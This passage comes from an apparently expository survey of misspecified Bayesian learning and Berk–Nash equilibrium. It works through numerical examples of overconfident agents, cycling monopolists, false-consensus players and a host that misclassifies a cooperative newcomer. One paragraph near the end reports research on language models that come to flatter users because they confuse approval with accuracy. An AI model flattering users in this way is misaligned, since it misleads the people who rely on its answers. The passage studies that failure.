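To see how it gets there, suppose that it begins with the correct belief about the return and maintains each level of effort until the new data outweigh all the old:

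| Effort | Output the agent expects | Average output | New belief about the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 20 | 2.50 |
| 2.50 | 16.25 | 14 | 2.15 |
| 2.15 | 13.25 | 12.62 | 2.05 |
| 2 (limit) | 12 | 12 | 2 |

After the first disappointment, the agent works less. Its output falls by more than it expects, because the true return to the effort it has withdrawn is higher than it believes. It takes this as further evidence of a low return. If its effort had been fixed at 4, its belief would have stopped at 2.50. Heidhues and colleagues call such learning self-defeating, because adjusting its effort takes the agent further from the truth and lowers its payoff. They proved that this happens whenever the best action rises with the unknown quantity and does not rise with ability. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) extends part of the analysis to agents that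 plan ahead and proves that greater overconfidence still leads to lower effort in equilibrium.

At an effort of 2, the agent expects an output of 12 and gets 12 on average. Heidhues and colleagues showed that the agent's data would even pass a statistical test comparing the noise it infers with the true noise distribution. Its results therefore give it no reason to doubt its ability.

Underconfidence does less damage. Suppose the agent thought its ability was 0. With effort fixed at 4, it would come to believe the return was 5. If it could adjust its effort, it would work harder, find the extra effort less productive than expected and settle on about 4.83, which is closer to the truth.

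Heidhues and colleagues also show that the more a wrong action lowers output in their setting, the further the agent's belief ends up from the truth. The agent must become more pessimistic to explain the larger shortfall. But they find that the false belief does no harm if ability and the unknown quantity affect output only through some combination of the two. For example, if a team's output depends only on the agent's effort and the team's total ability, an agent that overrates itself will underrate its teammates by just enough to get the total right, and it will choose the right effort.

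In several of their applications, the false belief is about another person. A manager disappointed by a team's results concludes that a subordinate is less able than expected and takes more control. The subordinate loses motivation and does worse work, so the manager tightens control again. Someone who overestimates their own attractiveness may conclude that a partner is not very nice and become more assertive, which leads the partner to treat them worse. Heidhues and colleagues cite descriptions of similar spirals in research on management and aggression, but call this evidence casual.

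*How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?* (2020) also found some experimental support for the theory. Its subjects could not separate the effect of their own ability from that of a marker's unknown accuracy. Overconfident subjects reduced their effort, and their beliefs about the marker became less accurate as they learned.

The false belief can also concern whole groups. *Overconfidence and Prejudice* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2025) models overconfident people who learn about groups in society by observing their own and others' successes. The average person comes to see their own group too favourably, and is most likely to hold negative opinions of groups they compete with. Information about the economic or social forces affecting another group can reduce the prejudice, but information about that group's achievements does not.

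### Two overconfident agents

When two such agents work together, each one's effort can change what the other learns. Ba and Gindin (2021), in *A Multi-Agent Model of Misspecified Learning with Overconfidence*, call this an informational externality. One of their examples has two engineers on a joint project of unknown quality θ. With simple numbers, an engineer who exerts effort a while the colleague exerts effort b receives, apart from noise,

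(a + b)θ + ability + ab − a²

The true quality is 10. Engineers who knew this would both exert an effort of 10 and earn 200 points plus their ability. Now suppose that each overrates their own ability by 18 points. To explain their results, they must believe in a quality of

θ = 10 − 18 / (a + b)

The colleague's effort b appears in this formula. The more the two work, the more their results depend on the project's quality, and the less an engineer has to underrate it to account for the missing 18 points. In equilibrium, both believe that the quality is 9 and exert an effort of 9. If the colleague's effort were fixed at 10, the engineer's belief would be about 9.08. Each engineer's reduced effort makes the other's belief slightly worse, which Ba and Gindin call mutually reinforcing learning.

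The engineers also form false beliefs about each other. Each sees the other's results but thinks the project is worse than it is, and so overrates the colleague's ability too, by the same 18 points. In other settings, overconfident agents may instead explain disappointing results by underestimating their counterpart's ability, as Ba and Gindin (2023) report in the journal version of *A multi-agent model of misspecified learning with overconfidence*. Agents misjudge whichever quantities their model does not fix in advance.

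Overconfidence costs the engineers 20 points each, because they earn 180 plus their ability. In Ba and Gindin's second example, it helps. Two investment firms put money into the same industry, and each firm's investment lowers the other's return. Apart from noise, a firm that invests a while the other invests b receives

aθ − ab + ability − a²

where θ describes the industry's prospects and is truly 30. Firms that knew this would each invest 10 and earn 100 points plus their ability. This is too much investment from their joint point of view, since neither takes account of the harm it does to the other. If both invested 7.5, they would earn 112.5.

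If each firm overrates its ability by 27 points, it concludes that the industry's prospects are θ = 30 − 27/a, where a is its own investment. In equilibrium, both firms believe that θ is 27 and invest 9, and each earns 108 points plus its ability. In both examples, the equilibrium is unique if efforts and investments must lie between 5 and 13. The firms' learning is also mutually limiting, because when one firm invests less, the other has a reason to invest more. Investing more makes that firm's results depend more on the industry's prospects, which brings its estimate of them closer to the truth.

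Ba and Gindin show that, in general, a small amount of overconfidence raises an agent's payoff if it moves the other agent's effort in the direction that benefits the first. Overconfidence lowers effort in both of these examples, which is good for a rival investor and bad for a fellow engineer. When there is only one agent, overconfidence can only reduce the payoff or leave it unchanged. This matters for whether agents with wrong models would survive competition with better-informed ones. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) studies that question by comparing the payoffs that different kinds of agents earn in equilibrium.

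### How it differs from Nash and self-confirming equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, players act optimally on correct beliefs. In a self-confirming equilibrium, a concept game theorists developed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, players still act optimally on their beliefs, but those beliefs only have to agree with everything the players observe. They may be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently. For example, a person who never tries a restaurant because they wrongly think it is bad can be in a self-confirming equilibrium.

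The 2016 paper by Esponda and Pouzo shows that if each player's set of hypotheses contains the truth, every Berk–Nash equilibrium is also a self-confirming equilibrium. If, in addition, each player's best-fitting hypotheses all make the same predictions for every action, including those the player never takes, the equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. When a player's set doesn't contain the truth, a Berk–Nash equilibrium need not be either, because players can be wrong even about things they observe all the time.

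One of their examples is based on a story told by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. An instructor sees a student perform, praises or criticises the student, and then sees a second performance. The two performances are independent, so the feedback has no effect. But the instructor assumes that the second performance equals the first plus the effect of the feedback plus noise. Students who did badly tend to do better next time, and students who did well tend to do worse. The instructor therefore concludes that criticism helps and praise harms.

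The instructor also incurs a penalty for dishonest feedback, proportional to the performance's distance from the average. Without the false belief, they would criticise only below-average performances. Suppose performances have a standard normal distribution and the penalty is 1.81 times that distance. In equilibrium, the instructor criticises every performance up to one standard deviation above the average, or about 84% of them. They believe that criticism raises the next performance by 0.29 and praise lowers it by 1.53. They have tried both kinds of feedback many times and seen every result, so a lack of evidence cannot explain the error.

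The overconfident agent is a less clear-cut case. At an effort of 2, it predicts its output correctly and is wrong only about other levels of effort, so its final state is also a self-confirming equilibrium. But experimenting would not correct its beliefs. Suppose it alternates between efforts of 2 and 4, with average outputs of 12 and 20. An agent willing to revise its belief about its ability could solve (ability + 2)θ = 12 and (ability + 4)θ = 20, and would find an ability of 1 and a return, θ, of 4. The overconfident agent can adjust only the return. Its best fit is 2.32, which predicts outputs of 13.92 and 18.56, both wrong.

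An agent with a wrong model can still behave correctly if the model is right about the quantity its decision depends on. Esponda and Pouzo consider a worker who faces a progressive income tax but doesn't realise that the marginal rate, the tax on an extra unit of income, rises with income. If the worker assumes that tax is a fixed percentage of income, they learn the average rate, which is lower than the marginal rate, and work too much. If they assume a fixed amount plus a fixed percentage, their model is also wrong, but when random variation in income is normally distributed, they learn the correct expected marginal rate at their usual income and work the right amount.

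### Beliefs about another agent's type

One limitation of the version of Berk–Nash equilibrium for games in Esponda and Pouzo's 2026 chapter is that it assumes players know how often the others take each action. Players can be wrong about what follows from those actions, but not about their frequencies. Esponda and Pouzo justify this by supposing that players see one another's actions and keep count. A host that kept count would know that the newcomer helps in 60% of rounds when the host works alone, so it could not believe the newcomer was an adversary that helps in only 40%.

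The more general version in the 2016 paper does allow such a belief, because a hypothesis can describe the other players' strategies as well as the rest of the environment. Each hypothesised type is then one possible value of θ, and the outcome is the newcomer's action, which the host observes. An "adversary" helps with probability 0.4 whatever the host does, and D(θ, σ) measures how badly this prediction fits the newcomer's behaviour, weighted by how often the host shares or works alone. This calculation is why "work alone and believe in an adversary" was an equilibrium at the start of this section.

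A false belief about a person can also fit the chapter's narrower version if it concerns something other than how often they act in a certain way. For example, the host might know exactly how often the newcomer helps but misjudge how much the help contributes. If joint results fell short of an overconfident host's expectations, it could conclude that the newcomer's help was poor, as the manager did with the subordinate.

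Both versions treat the other players' behaviour as stable and leave out attempts to influence what those players learn. A newcomer that understood how the host learns might help more in the early rounds than it otherwise would, to make sure the host classed it as a partner. Esponda and Pouzo point out that if players try to influence one another's learning, play may settle somewhere that is not even a Nash equilibrium. Analysing such behaviour would also require specifying what each player believes about how the others learn, what it thinks they believe about its own learning, and so on without end.

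## Which false beliefs last, and which drift or cycle?

If an agent's actions settle, they settle at a Berk–Nash equilibrium. But a problem can have several such equilibria, or none in which the agent always takes the same action. Even at an equilibrium, a run of unusual outcomes may push the agent away permanently.

### A margin that bad luck cannot overturn

Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, showed that uniform strictness determines whether an agent with finitely many actions stays at an equilibrium. An action is a uniformly strict equilibrium if it is the only best choice under every belief that best fits the data the action produces. An ordinary Berk–Nash equilibrium only requires the action to be a best choice, possibly tied with others, under one of those beliefs.

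One of their examples is a seller that misunderstands its rivals. In each period, the seller meets a new rival. The seller produces a and the rival produces y, where each output is 1 or 2, and the seller earns a(4.5 − a − y). Rivals see the seller's output before they choose their own. They produce 2 with probability 2/3 if the seller produced 1, and 1/3 if the seller produced 2. The seller wrongly thinks that rivals choose without seeing its output, so it tries to learn a single probability p that a rival produces 2.

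The seller expects to earn 2.5 − p from producing 1 and 3 − 2p from producing 2, so it prefers the lower output whenever p is above 1/2. If it always produces 1, it comes to believe that p is 2/3. It then expects 1.83 from the lower output and 1.67 from the higher one, so it keeps producing 1, although producing 2 would actually earn 2.33. If it always produces 2, it comes to believe that p is 1/3 and prefers the higher output. Both outputs are uniformly strict equilibria, because each leads to a single best-fitting belief under which that output is the only best choice.

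To see how likely the seller is to switch, suppose it starts with a uniform prior over p. Its estimate of p is above 1/2 exactly when it has seen more rivals produce 2 than 1. While the seller produces 1, the lead of 2s over 1s grows by one each period with probability 2/3 and shrinks by one with probability 1/3. In such a random walk, a lead of d has a (1/2)ᵈ chance of ever disappearing. For a lead of 10, which takes about 30 periods to build on average, that chance is one in 1,024.

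Fudenberg and colleagues proved a general version of this. They call an action uniformly stable if an agent who starts close enough to the best-fitting beliefs will settle on that action with probability arbitrarily close to one. They showed that an action is uniformly stable exactly when it is a uniformly strict equilibrium.

One half of the proof starts from the fact that, near the best-fitting beliefs, the equilibrium action's payoff is higher than every alternative's by at least some fixed margin. An agent that plans ahead may also value an alternative for what it could reveal, but this value is too small to outweigh the margin because the equilibrium action is best under almost every hypothesis the agent still takes seriously. The agent therefore repeats that action, and the new data tend to keep its belief where it is. The other half covers the case where a different action is at least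 as good under one of the best-fitting hypotheses. An agent that starts out certain of that hypothesis can then choose the different action forever.

### Which equilibrium the agent reaches

Stability concerns agents already near an equilibrium. Whether an agent gets there from elsewhere depends on how it thinks its actions affect outcomes. If it believes they have no effect, as the seller does, it has a positive probability of ending up at any uniformly strict equilibrium, starting from any prior that excludes none of its hypotheses. This is because some finite sequence of outcomes, which has a positive probability, would bring the agent's belief close to the equilibrium, where the stability result applies. Fudenberg and colleagues call such an equilibrium positively attractive.

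A positive probability can still be tiny. If the seller starts with a uniform prior and breaks ties at random, it ends up at the less profitable output half the time. If it instead started with a prior equivalent to having seen 20 more rivals produce 2 than produce 1, its chance of ever trying the higher output would be about one in a million.

An agent that knows its actions matter may have no chance of reaching a good equilibrium. In another of their examples, a central bank chooses between pegging its currency to the dollar and letting it float. Pegging is better and is a uniformly strict equilibrium. The bank thinks the probability of a speculative attack on a peg is either 10%, the true value, or 90%. If it starts out confident enough in 90%, it lets the currency float and so gets no evidence about attacks on a peg. It then never switches to a peg, however patient it is.

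An agent can also get stuck by underestimating how much its actions matter. In one example, an agent chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2, earning half its effort if it succeeds and losing half if it fails. With full effort, it succeeds 90% of the time and earns 0.8 points on average. With no effort, it succeeds one time in 12. The agent thinks that each unit of effort raises the chance of success by only 1/6, and it tries to learn a skill level that shifts all three chances equally. If it makes no effort, it concludes from its rare successes that full effort would succeed only five times in 12 and lose 1/6 of a point on average. If it makes full effort, it learns that its skill is high and keeps making full effort. As long as the agent's prior excludes no skill level, it has a positive probability of getting stuck at either no effort or full effort.

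Being more patient sometimes doesn't help an agent, even when evidence is available. Suppose an agent thinks that trying one action reveals nothing about the others. Suppose also that, under one of the hypotheses that best fit an action's results, the action is worse than some alternative would be even under the hypothesis least favorable to that alternative, among those the agent considers. Fudenberg and colleagues proved that the agent then gives up the action after finitely many tries, even if it is truly the best one. If the agent's hypotheses included the truth, its chance of settling on a wrong action would approach zero as its patience increased.

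### Cycles

An agent can settle on a single action only if that action is, roughly, a best choice under every one of the agent's best-fitting hypotheses. Fudenberg and colleagues call this a uniform equilibrium. If none exists, the agent keeps switching between actions.

For example, a monopolist can charge 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. Its customers' valuations are spread evenly from 3 to 7, but it thinks they are spread evenly either from 0 to 8 or from 2 to 10. At a price of 5, half of the customers buy. The low range predicts 37.5% and the high range 62.5%, so the two fit equally well, and the odds between them wander without drift, as in Berk's coin example. A monopolist that maximises current revenue charges 5 while it thinks the high range is more probable. Sooner or later, a run of poor sales makes the low range seem more probable, and the monopolist cuts the price to 4. At that price, 75% of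 customers buy, exactly as the high range predicts, so the monopolist eventually returns to 5. It stays at 4 only briefly on average, while its average stay at 5 is infinite. In the long run it charges 5 almost all the time, but it keeps returning to 4.

The best-known cycle comes from an example the economist Yaw Nyarko published in 1991. In Esponda and Pouzo's version, a monopolist chooses a price of 2 or 10. It sells an average of 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high price, so its average revenue is 68 or 20. The monopolist believes that average sales equal α − β × price, with α between 33 and 40 and β between 3 and 3.5. The true values, α = 42 and β = 4, lie outside these ranges.

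| What the monopolist does | Best-fitting α and β | Revenue it expects at 2 | Revenue it expects at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always charges 2 | 40 and 3 | 68 | 100 |
| Always charges 10 | α = 2 + 10β, with β from 3.1 to 3.5 | 53.6 to 60 | 20 |
| Charges 10 in one period out of 36 | 40 and 10/3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

If the monopolist always charges 2, it underestimates how steeply demand falls and wants to try 10. If it always charges 10, it wants to go back to 2. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which it charges 10 in 1/36 of all periods. Esponda and Pouzo show that the actual share converges to 1/36, because the monopolist charges the high price when the share is below that level, which raises it, and the low price when the share is above, which lowers it.

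The monopolist's belief also converges, to α = 40 and β = 10/3. Under that belief, the two prices look almost equally good, so small changes in the evidence keep reversing the monopolist's choice and the price never settles. The monopolist earns about 1.3 points less revenue per period than it would by always charging 2.

In Nyarko's example, the agent always takes the action that looks best. Many learning algorithms use Thompson sampling instead: in each round, the agent draws one hypothesis at random, with the probabilities given by its posterior, and acts as if that hypothesis were true. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, classified what happens to such an agent if it has two actions and two hypotheses that recommend different ones:

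- If each hypothesis fits better when the agent takes the action it recommends, the agent becomes certain of one of them, and chance helps to decide which.
- If the same hypothesis fits better under both actions, the agent becomes certain of that one.
- If each hypothesis fits worse when the agent takes the action it recommends, the posterior never settles. It keeps moving between the two hypotheses, and only the share of time it spends at each level of confidence becomes stable.

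A host would be in the last of these situations if a newcomer helped less when the host shared the task than when the host worked alone. The agent's posterior keeps fluctuating, unlike the belief of Nyarko's monopolist, and Dai and colleagues describe this outcome as outside the Berk–Nash framework. The agent keeps taking the worse action in a fixed share of rounds, so its average loss never shrinks to zero. Dai and colleagues also analyzed longer lists of hypotheses. Under a mild symmetry assumption, permanent movement among all the hypotheses becomes harder to sustain as the list grows, so agents with long lists should usually end up with one hypothesis or a few.

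### Small errors that lead to extreme beliefs

Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii showed in 2023 that an agent whose model is almost right can still end up with beliefs that are far from the truth if its evidence becomes less informative as it grows more certain. Esponda and Pouzo present a simple case, to which we can add numbers.

Suppose a person wants to learn whether their ability is 0.2 or 0.6. In each period, they choose an effort and succeed with probability effort × ability + 0.31, but they believe the constant is 0.30. They make an effort only while they are unsure of their ability, so their effort falls towards zero as they approach certainty.

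If the true ability is 0.2 and the effort is 0.5, the person succeeds 41% of the time. The true hypothesis predicts 40% and the false one 60%, so the evidence strongly favours the true hypothesis. As the person becomes more confident in it, they put in less effort. At an effort of 0.02, they succeed 31.4% of the time. The true hypothesis now predicts 30.4% and the false one 31.2%, so the false one fits better.

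The person therefore can't become certain of the truth, because the evidence favours the false hypothesis once their effort falls below about 0.05. When they are nearly certain of the false hypothesis, their effort is also low and the evidence still favours it, so the false belief can last. With probability one, they eventually become convinced that their ability is 0.6. With more than two possible abilities, they end up believing they have the highest one, whatever their true ability is.

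A smaller error leads to the same eventual result. If the person thought the base rate was 0.309, the evidence would turn at an effort of about 0.005, and they would still reach that point on the way to certainty. But with a smaller error, the person gets closer to the truth before the evidence turns, so a nearly correct belief can last longer.

Frick, Iijima and Ishii found a similar fragility in 2020 among people who learn from one another. Each person sees one noisy piece of evidence and then learns mostly by watching others, but is slightly wrong about what the others are like. Suppose people are deciding whether to buy a product and slightly underestimate how much others like such products. They see more buyers than they expected and conclude that the product is better than they thought. More people then buy it, which again exceeds expectations, so opinions of the product keep rising.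 Once everyone acts on the shared opinion, the number of buyers no longer depends on the product's true quality, so nothing corrects the error. If people also received new evidence about quality in every period, a small misjudgement would cause only a small error.

### Assuming that others share one's view

Murooka and Yamamoto (2025) showed in *Bayesian Learning When Players Are Misspecified about Others* that learning can fail even with informative feedback in every period. The players in their model overestimate how much others share their view, a tendency psychologists call the false-consensus effect. Murooka and Yamamoto cite a range of experiments that found this effect, including one in which it persisted after subjects saw informative evidence about other people's tastes.

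In their main example, two colleagues work on a project, and each privately chooses how much to shirk, from 0 to 1. Apart from noise, the project's output is

capability − θ × (total shirking)

where θ measures the damage that shirking does. Its true value is 0.8, and both players know that it lies between 0.7 and 0.9. Each player also benefits privately from shirking, and the best amount turns out to be one minus the player's estimate of θ. Each has an opinion about the team's capability and takes it for granted that the other has the same opinion, and therefore the same estimate of θ.

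If the two opinions about capability are the same and nearly correct, the players' estimates always agree, and both learn θ almost correctly. If one player is slightly more confident, they draw slightly different conclusions from the same results. Suppose their estimates of θ have reached 0.79 and 0.81. They then shirk by 0.21 and 0.19, which lowers output by 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32. The first player thinks total shirking was 0.42, so the results suggest a θ of 0.32/0.42 = 0.76. The second thinks it was 0.38, so the same results suggest a θ of 0.84. (This ignores the small difference in their opinions about capability.) A gap of 0.02 between their estimates has produced evidence that is 0.08 apart.

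Murooka and Yamamoto proved that if both players' opinions about capability are close to the truth but differ at all, their beliefs about θ move to opposite extremes with probability one. One player ends up believing that θ is 0.7 and the other 0.9. If each player knew the other's opinion, both would learn θ almost correctly, so overconfidence alone does not cause the failure. Even if only one player is biased, that player's belief cannot settle near the truth, though a fully rational colleague would learn it.

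The result extends to a class of games in which players see a noisy public outcome every period. The outcome's average depends linearly on θ, and the outcome always carries some information about θ. Suppose a player raises its estimate of θ and assumes the other player does the same. The outcome it expects then changes directly, with actions held fixed, and indirectly, through the changes in both players' actions. Correct learning fails if the indirect effect is opposite in sign to the direct effect and larger in size.

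In the shirking example, the direct effect is −0.4 per unit of θ and the indirect effect is +1.6. The ratio of their sizes is 4, the same factor by which the gap grew above. This ratio is 3 in a contest between two rivals, and about 1.6 in a team in which one member's effort can replace the other's. Two firms that compete by choosing quantities meet the condition only if producing more lowers the cost of an additional unit.

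In all these games, if players have even a slight tendency to project their views onto others, their beliefs have zero probability of converging to the nearly correct equilibrium. This holds for almost all small errors about the fixed quantity, such as the team's capability.

It is less clear that real players would stay at the extremes. There, they would shirk by 0.3 and 0.1, and output would fall by 0.32. The first player would expect a fall of 0.42 and the second 0.18, so the results would surprise both forever. Murooka and Yamamoto acknowledge that such players might revise their models and regard the fragility of nearly correct beliefs as their main finding. A Berk–Nash equilibrium allows such permanent surprises, but *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) defines a stricter equilibrium that rules them out.

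### Narrowing down behaviour that may never settle

Even if an agent's actions never converge, we may be able to rule out some of them. In *Berk-Nash Rationalizability*, Esponda and Pouzo (2025) start with all the available actions and remove those the agent could not justify. An action remains if it is optimal under some belief that best fits the data from some mixture of the remaining actions. They repeat this step until they can remove no more actions, and call those that are left rationalizable. They proved that, with probability one, every action the agent takes infinitely often is rationalizable.

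The overconfident agent who thought its ability was 4 is an example. Its best effort equals its estimate of the return to effort. If it can choose any effort from 0 to 4, the resulting data support estimates between 1 and 2.5, so only efforts in that range remain. Data from those efforts support estimates between 1.60 and 2.15. The next round narrows the range to between 1.86 and 2.05, and further rounds keep shrinking it towards 2. The agent's effort must therefore converge to 2, wherever it starts.

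The method gives less information when several actions remain. For the monopolist with five prices, it leaves prices 4 and 5. For Nyarko's monopolist, it removes neither price, and it cannot show that the monopolist charges the high price only once in 36 periods.

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply the method to language models. They describe a model that learns from users' feedback but can't distinguish approval from accuracy, and derive when flattering users becomes a stable habit and when the model's behaviour cycles. They propose calling a system safe only if all its rationalizable actions are safe. Their experiments on six families of models produced patterns that match the theory's predictions. This supports the theory only indirectly, because a model could behave in these ways without holding and updating beliefs as the theory assumes.

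The conditions for a lasting belief, a drifting one and a cycle are:

| Long-run outcome | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A false belief lasts | The agent's action is the only best choice under every belief that best fits the data from that action | The seller whose rivals react to its output |
| A nearly correct belief drifts to an extreme | Evidence becomes uninformative as the agent approaches certainty, while a small error in its model remains | The person learning about their ability |
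| Two players' nearly correct beliefs drift apart | Each assumes that the other shares its view, and the indirect effect of their beliefs on the outcome opposes and exceeds the direct effect | The colleagues who shirk |
| Actions cycle | For every action, some best-fitting hypothesis makes a different action better | The two monopolists |
| The belief itself keeps moving | The agent uses Thompson sampling, and each of its two hypotheses fits worse when the agent takes the action it recommends | A host whose newcomer helps less when trusted |

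## When is a cooperative newcomer permanently classed as an adversary?

A host can permanently class a cooperative newcomer as an adversary for two reasons. The newcomer may help too irregularly to match the host's idea of a partner, or it may help less because the host is guarding against it. A small model based on the theorems of Berk and of Fudenberg and colleagues illustrates both cases. Its numbers are examples, and nobody has measured them in real agents.

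In each round, the newcomer either helps or harms, and the host chooses whether to be open or guarded. An open host gains one point from help and loses two from harm. A guarded host's score doesn't change, but it still sees what the newcomer did. The host considers the same two types as before, a partner that helps in 95% of rounds and an adversary that helps in 40%, and it assumes that neither reacts to its choices. The newcomer's help rate may actually depend on whether the host is open or guarded. The host looks one round ahead and chooses the option with the higher expected score.

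If the newcomer helps with probability h, opening earns on average

h − 2(1 − h) = 3h − 2

points, so the break-even help rate is 66.7%. A host that is sure of "partner" expects 0.85 points from opening, and one that is sure of "adversary" expects −0.80. In between, the host opens if it gives "partner" a probability above 16/33, or about 48.5%. At even odds it predicts help in 67.5% of rounds and opens, but only just.

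With these two types, the log odds in favour of "partner" change per round by an average of

3.350h − 2.485

which is zero at the dividing line of 74.2%. The dividing line depends only on the two hypotheses and the break-even rate only on the payoffs, so the two rates need not coincide.

The long-run outcome depends on which side of 74.2% the newcomer's two help rates fall:

| Help rate when the host is open | Help rate when it guards | Change in log odds per round, open | Change in log odds per round, guarded | Long-run outcome |
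|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | +0.53 | +0.20 | Trust |
| 70% | 70% | −0.14 | −0.14 | Suspicion |
| 85% | 60% | +0.36 | −0.47 | Trust or suspicion, depending on chance |
| 70% | 80% | −0.14 | +0.20 | The host alternates and is open 58% of the time |

### Both rates on the same side of the line

If both rates are above 74.2%, the host ends up open, and early bad luck only delays this. Suppose the newcomer in the table's top row harms the host in the first two rounds. The odds are then 144 to 1 against "partner", so the host guards. But the newcomer still helps in 80% of guarded rounds, so the host opens again after 25 to 30 rounds on average.

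If both rates are below 74.2%, the host ends up guarding. This is often right, because an open host loses points with a newcomer that helps it less than 66.7% of the time. But guarding is a mistake if the newcomer would help an open host between 66.7% and 74.2% of the time. For example, a newcomer whose rates are both 70% would earn an open host 0.10 points per round, but the host becomes certain that it is an adversary and permanently gives up those points.

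The size of this gap depends on how many points the host loses from a harmful act. If it lost one point, as in the earlier example of sharing a task, the break-even rate would be 50%, and the host would reject every newcomer that helped between 50% and 74.2% of the time. At a loss of about 2.87 points, the break-even rate is also 74.2% and the gap disappears. At larger losses, the host accepts some newcomers it should reject. If a harmful act lost it four points, an open host would lose 0.15 points per round with a newcomer that helped 77% of the time, but it would class the newcomer as a partner and expect to gain 0.75.

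If each harmful act takes two points from the host, a host that reads the newcomer's acts correctly can't lose much by wrongly rejecting it. The most helpful newcomer it would wrongly reject helps just under 74.2% of the time, and working with that newcomer would earn about 0.23 points per round. The loss can be larger if the newcomer helps in an unfamiliar way. Suppose it helps in 90% of rounds, but the host mistakes one helpful act in five for harm. The host then records help in only 72% of rounds and ends up guarding, although opening would earn 0.70 points per round. While the host guards, its score is zero whatever the newcomer does, so it cannot detect the misreading from its score.

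### A newcomer that helps less when the host guards

The loss can also be large when the newcomer reacts to the host. The newcomer in the table's third row helps in 85% of rounds when the host is open and in 60% when the host guards. Being open is worth 0.55 points per round at the 85% rate. Either trust or suspicion can therefore sustain itself, as with the earlier newcomer that helped in 80% of shared rounds and 60% of the others.

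Each of the host's two options is a uniformly strict equilibrium, because choosing it produces evidence that a single type fits best, and that type makes the same option the host's only best choice. The host believes that its choice doesn't influence the newcomer, but it does. Fudenberg and colleagues call this error causation neglect. The seller that misread its rivals made the same error. Like the seller, the host has a positive probability of settling on either option.

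Until the eighth harmful act, a host that starts from even odds is open exactly when it has seen at least three acts of help for every act of harm. Its record therefore behaves like a random walk that goes up by one after help and down by three after harm. The host ends up permanently open in a little under two-thirds of runs, and in the rest it ends up permanently guarding against a newcomer that would have helped it 85% of the time.

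The first few rounds strongly affect whether the host ends up open or guarded. A single harmful act in the first round puts the odds at 12 to 1 against "partner", and the host guards. To open again, the host needs to see three helpful acts in a row, or a longer run if more harm comes in between, and the newcomer is now less helpful. The host has about a one in three chance of ever opening again, and about a one in five chance of ending up open for good.

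A slight difference in the prior can have nearly as much effect. If the host gave "partner" an initial probability of 48% instead of 50%, it would guard in the first round, and the newcomer would help in that round with probability 0.60 instead of 0.85. Nothing else would change in the early rounds, because after one act of either kind the host would make the same choices with either prior. But the chance of lasting trust would fall from nearly two-thirds to about half.

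The more evidence a guarded host gathers, the less likely it is to open up again. When the odds against "partner" have reached 1,000 to 1, the chance that a lucky run of help will ever lead it to do so is about 5%, and at a million to 1 it is about 0.3%. "Permanently" here means that, with probability one, the host eventually stops changing its choice, although no single round fixes its belief.

The model assumes the drop from 85% to 60%, and there is some evidence that people react in this direction. In an experiment in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006), one person could impose a minimum level of performance on another, who then chose how much to do. Most people did less when they were controlled, and most of those who reacted badly took the control as a signal of distrust. The strength of this reaction varies between experiments, and in the model suspicion can sustain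 itself only if the rate falls by at least 11 percentage points from 85%.

Psychologists described this pattern of beliefs decades before economists defined Berk–Nash equilibrium. Kelley and Stahelski (1970), in *Social interaction basis of cooperators' and competitors' beliefs about others*, drew on experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They concluded that cooperative people believe others vary in how cooperative they are, while competitive people believe others are uniformly competitive. They argued that people's dispositions shape their behaviour, which determines what they see of others. A competitor meets cooperators too, but provokes them into competing. The host in the model can do the same without a competitive disposition if it has an unlucky start.

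### A newcomer that helps more when the host guards

If the newcomer helps in 70% of rounds when the host is open and in 80% when it guards, neither openness nor guarding is an equilibrium. The host keeps changing its mind, because being open produces evidence that the newcomer is an adversary, while guarding produces evidence that it is a partner.

The share of rounds in which it is open does settle. If x is that share, the overall help rate must lie exactly on the dividing line, or the log odds would drift away in one direction:

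0.70x + 0.80(1 − x) = 0.742

x ≈ 0.58

Nyarko's monopolist also alternated in fixed proportions, but its belief converged. The host's belief does not converge, because the two types fit the overall record equally well but make different predictions about the next round. The host is open in rounds when "partner" seems probable enough and guarded in the others. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, allow for such cases by using a looser definition of equilibrium, in which different beliefs may justify different actions. Esponda and Pouzo show that whenever the proportions in which an agent takes its actions converge, they converge to an equilibrium of this kind.

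The host repeatedly becomes suspicious of this newcomer but never permanently classes it as an adversary. The host earns about 0.06 points per round on average, compared with 0.10 if it were always open. The same mechanism can also lead the host to trust a newcomer that doesn't deserve it. If the newcomer helped in only 60% of rounds when the host was open and in 80% when the host guarded, its behavior in the guarded rounds would repeatedly restore the host's trust. The host would be open in about 29% of rounds and would lose an average of 0.20 points per open round.

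### The conditions for a lasting mistake

Three conditions together make the false classification stable:

1. While the host guards, "adversary" fits the newcomer's behaviour better than any other type on the list.
2. A host that is certain of "adversary" strictly prefers to guard.
3. No type on the list describes a cooperator that is clumsy, unfamiliar or reactive.

With two types of fixed help rates, the conditions reduce to inequalities. Let p be the partner's help rate, a the adversary's, and c the cost of harm relative to the gain from help. The dividing line is

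q* = ln[(1 − a)/(1 − p)] / ( ln[p/a] + ln[(1 − a)/(1 − p)] )

and the break-even rate is c/(1 + c). The host can settle permanently on the false belief, and lose by it, if the newcomer's rate when the host is open is above c/(1 + c), its rate under guard is below q*, and a is below c/(1 + c).

How often the newcomer helps when the host is open does not affect whether suspicion is stable. It affects only how much is lost through suspicion and how easily an open host becomes suspicious. A host can hold the same lasting false belief about a newcomer that would help in every round if trusted, but in only 60% under guard, as about the one that would help in 85% if trusted.

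If any one of the conditions is removed, the reactive newcomer is no longer permanently classed as an adversary. For example, if it helped in 78% of guarded rounds instead of 60%, "partner" would fit its guarded behavior better than "adversary", and the log odds of "partner" would rise by 0.13 per round. Even a host that began at 1,000 to 1 against "partner" would open again after roughly 57 rounds on average. It would then see an 85% help rate and tend to stay open.

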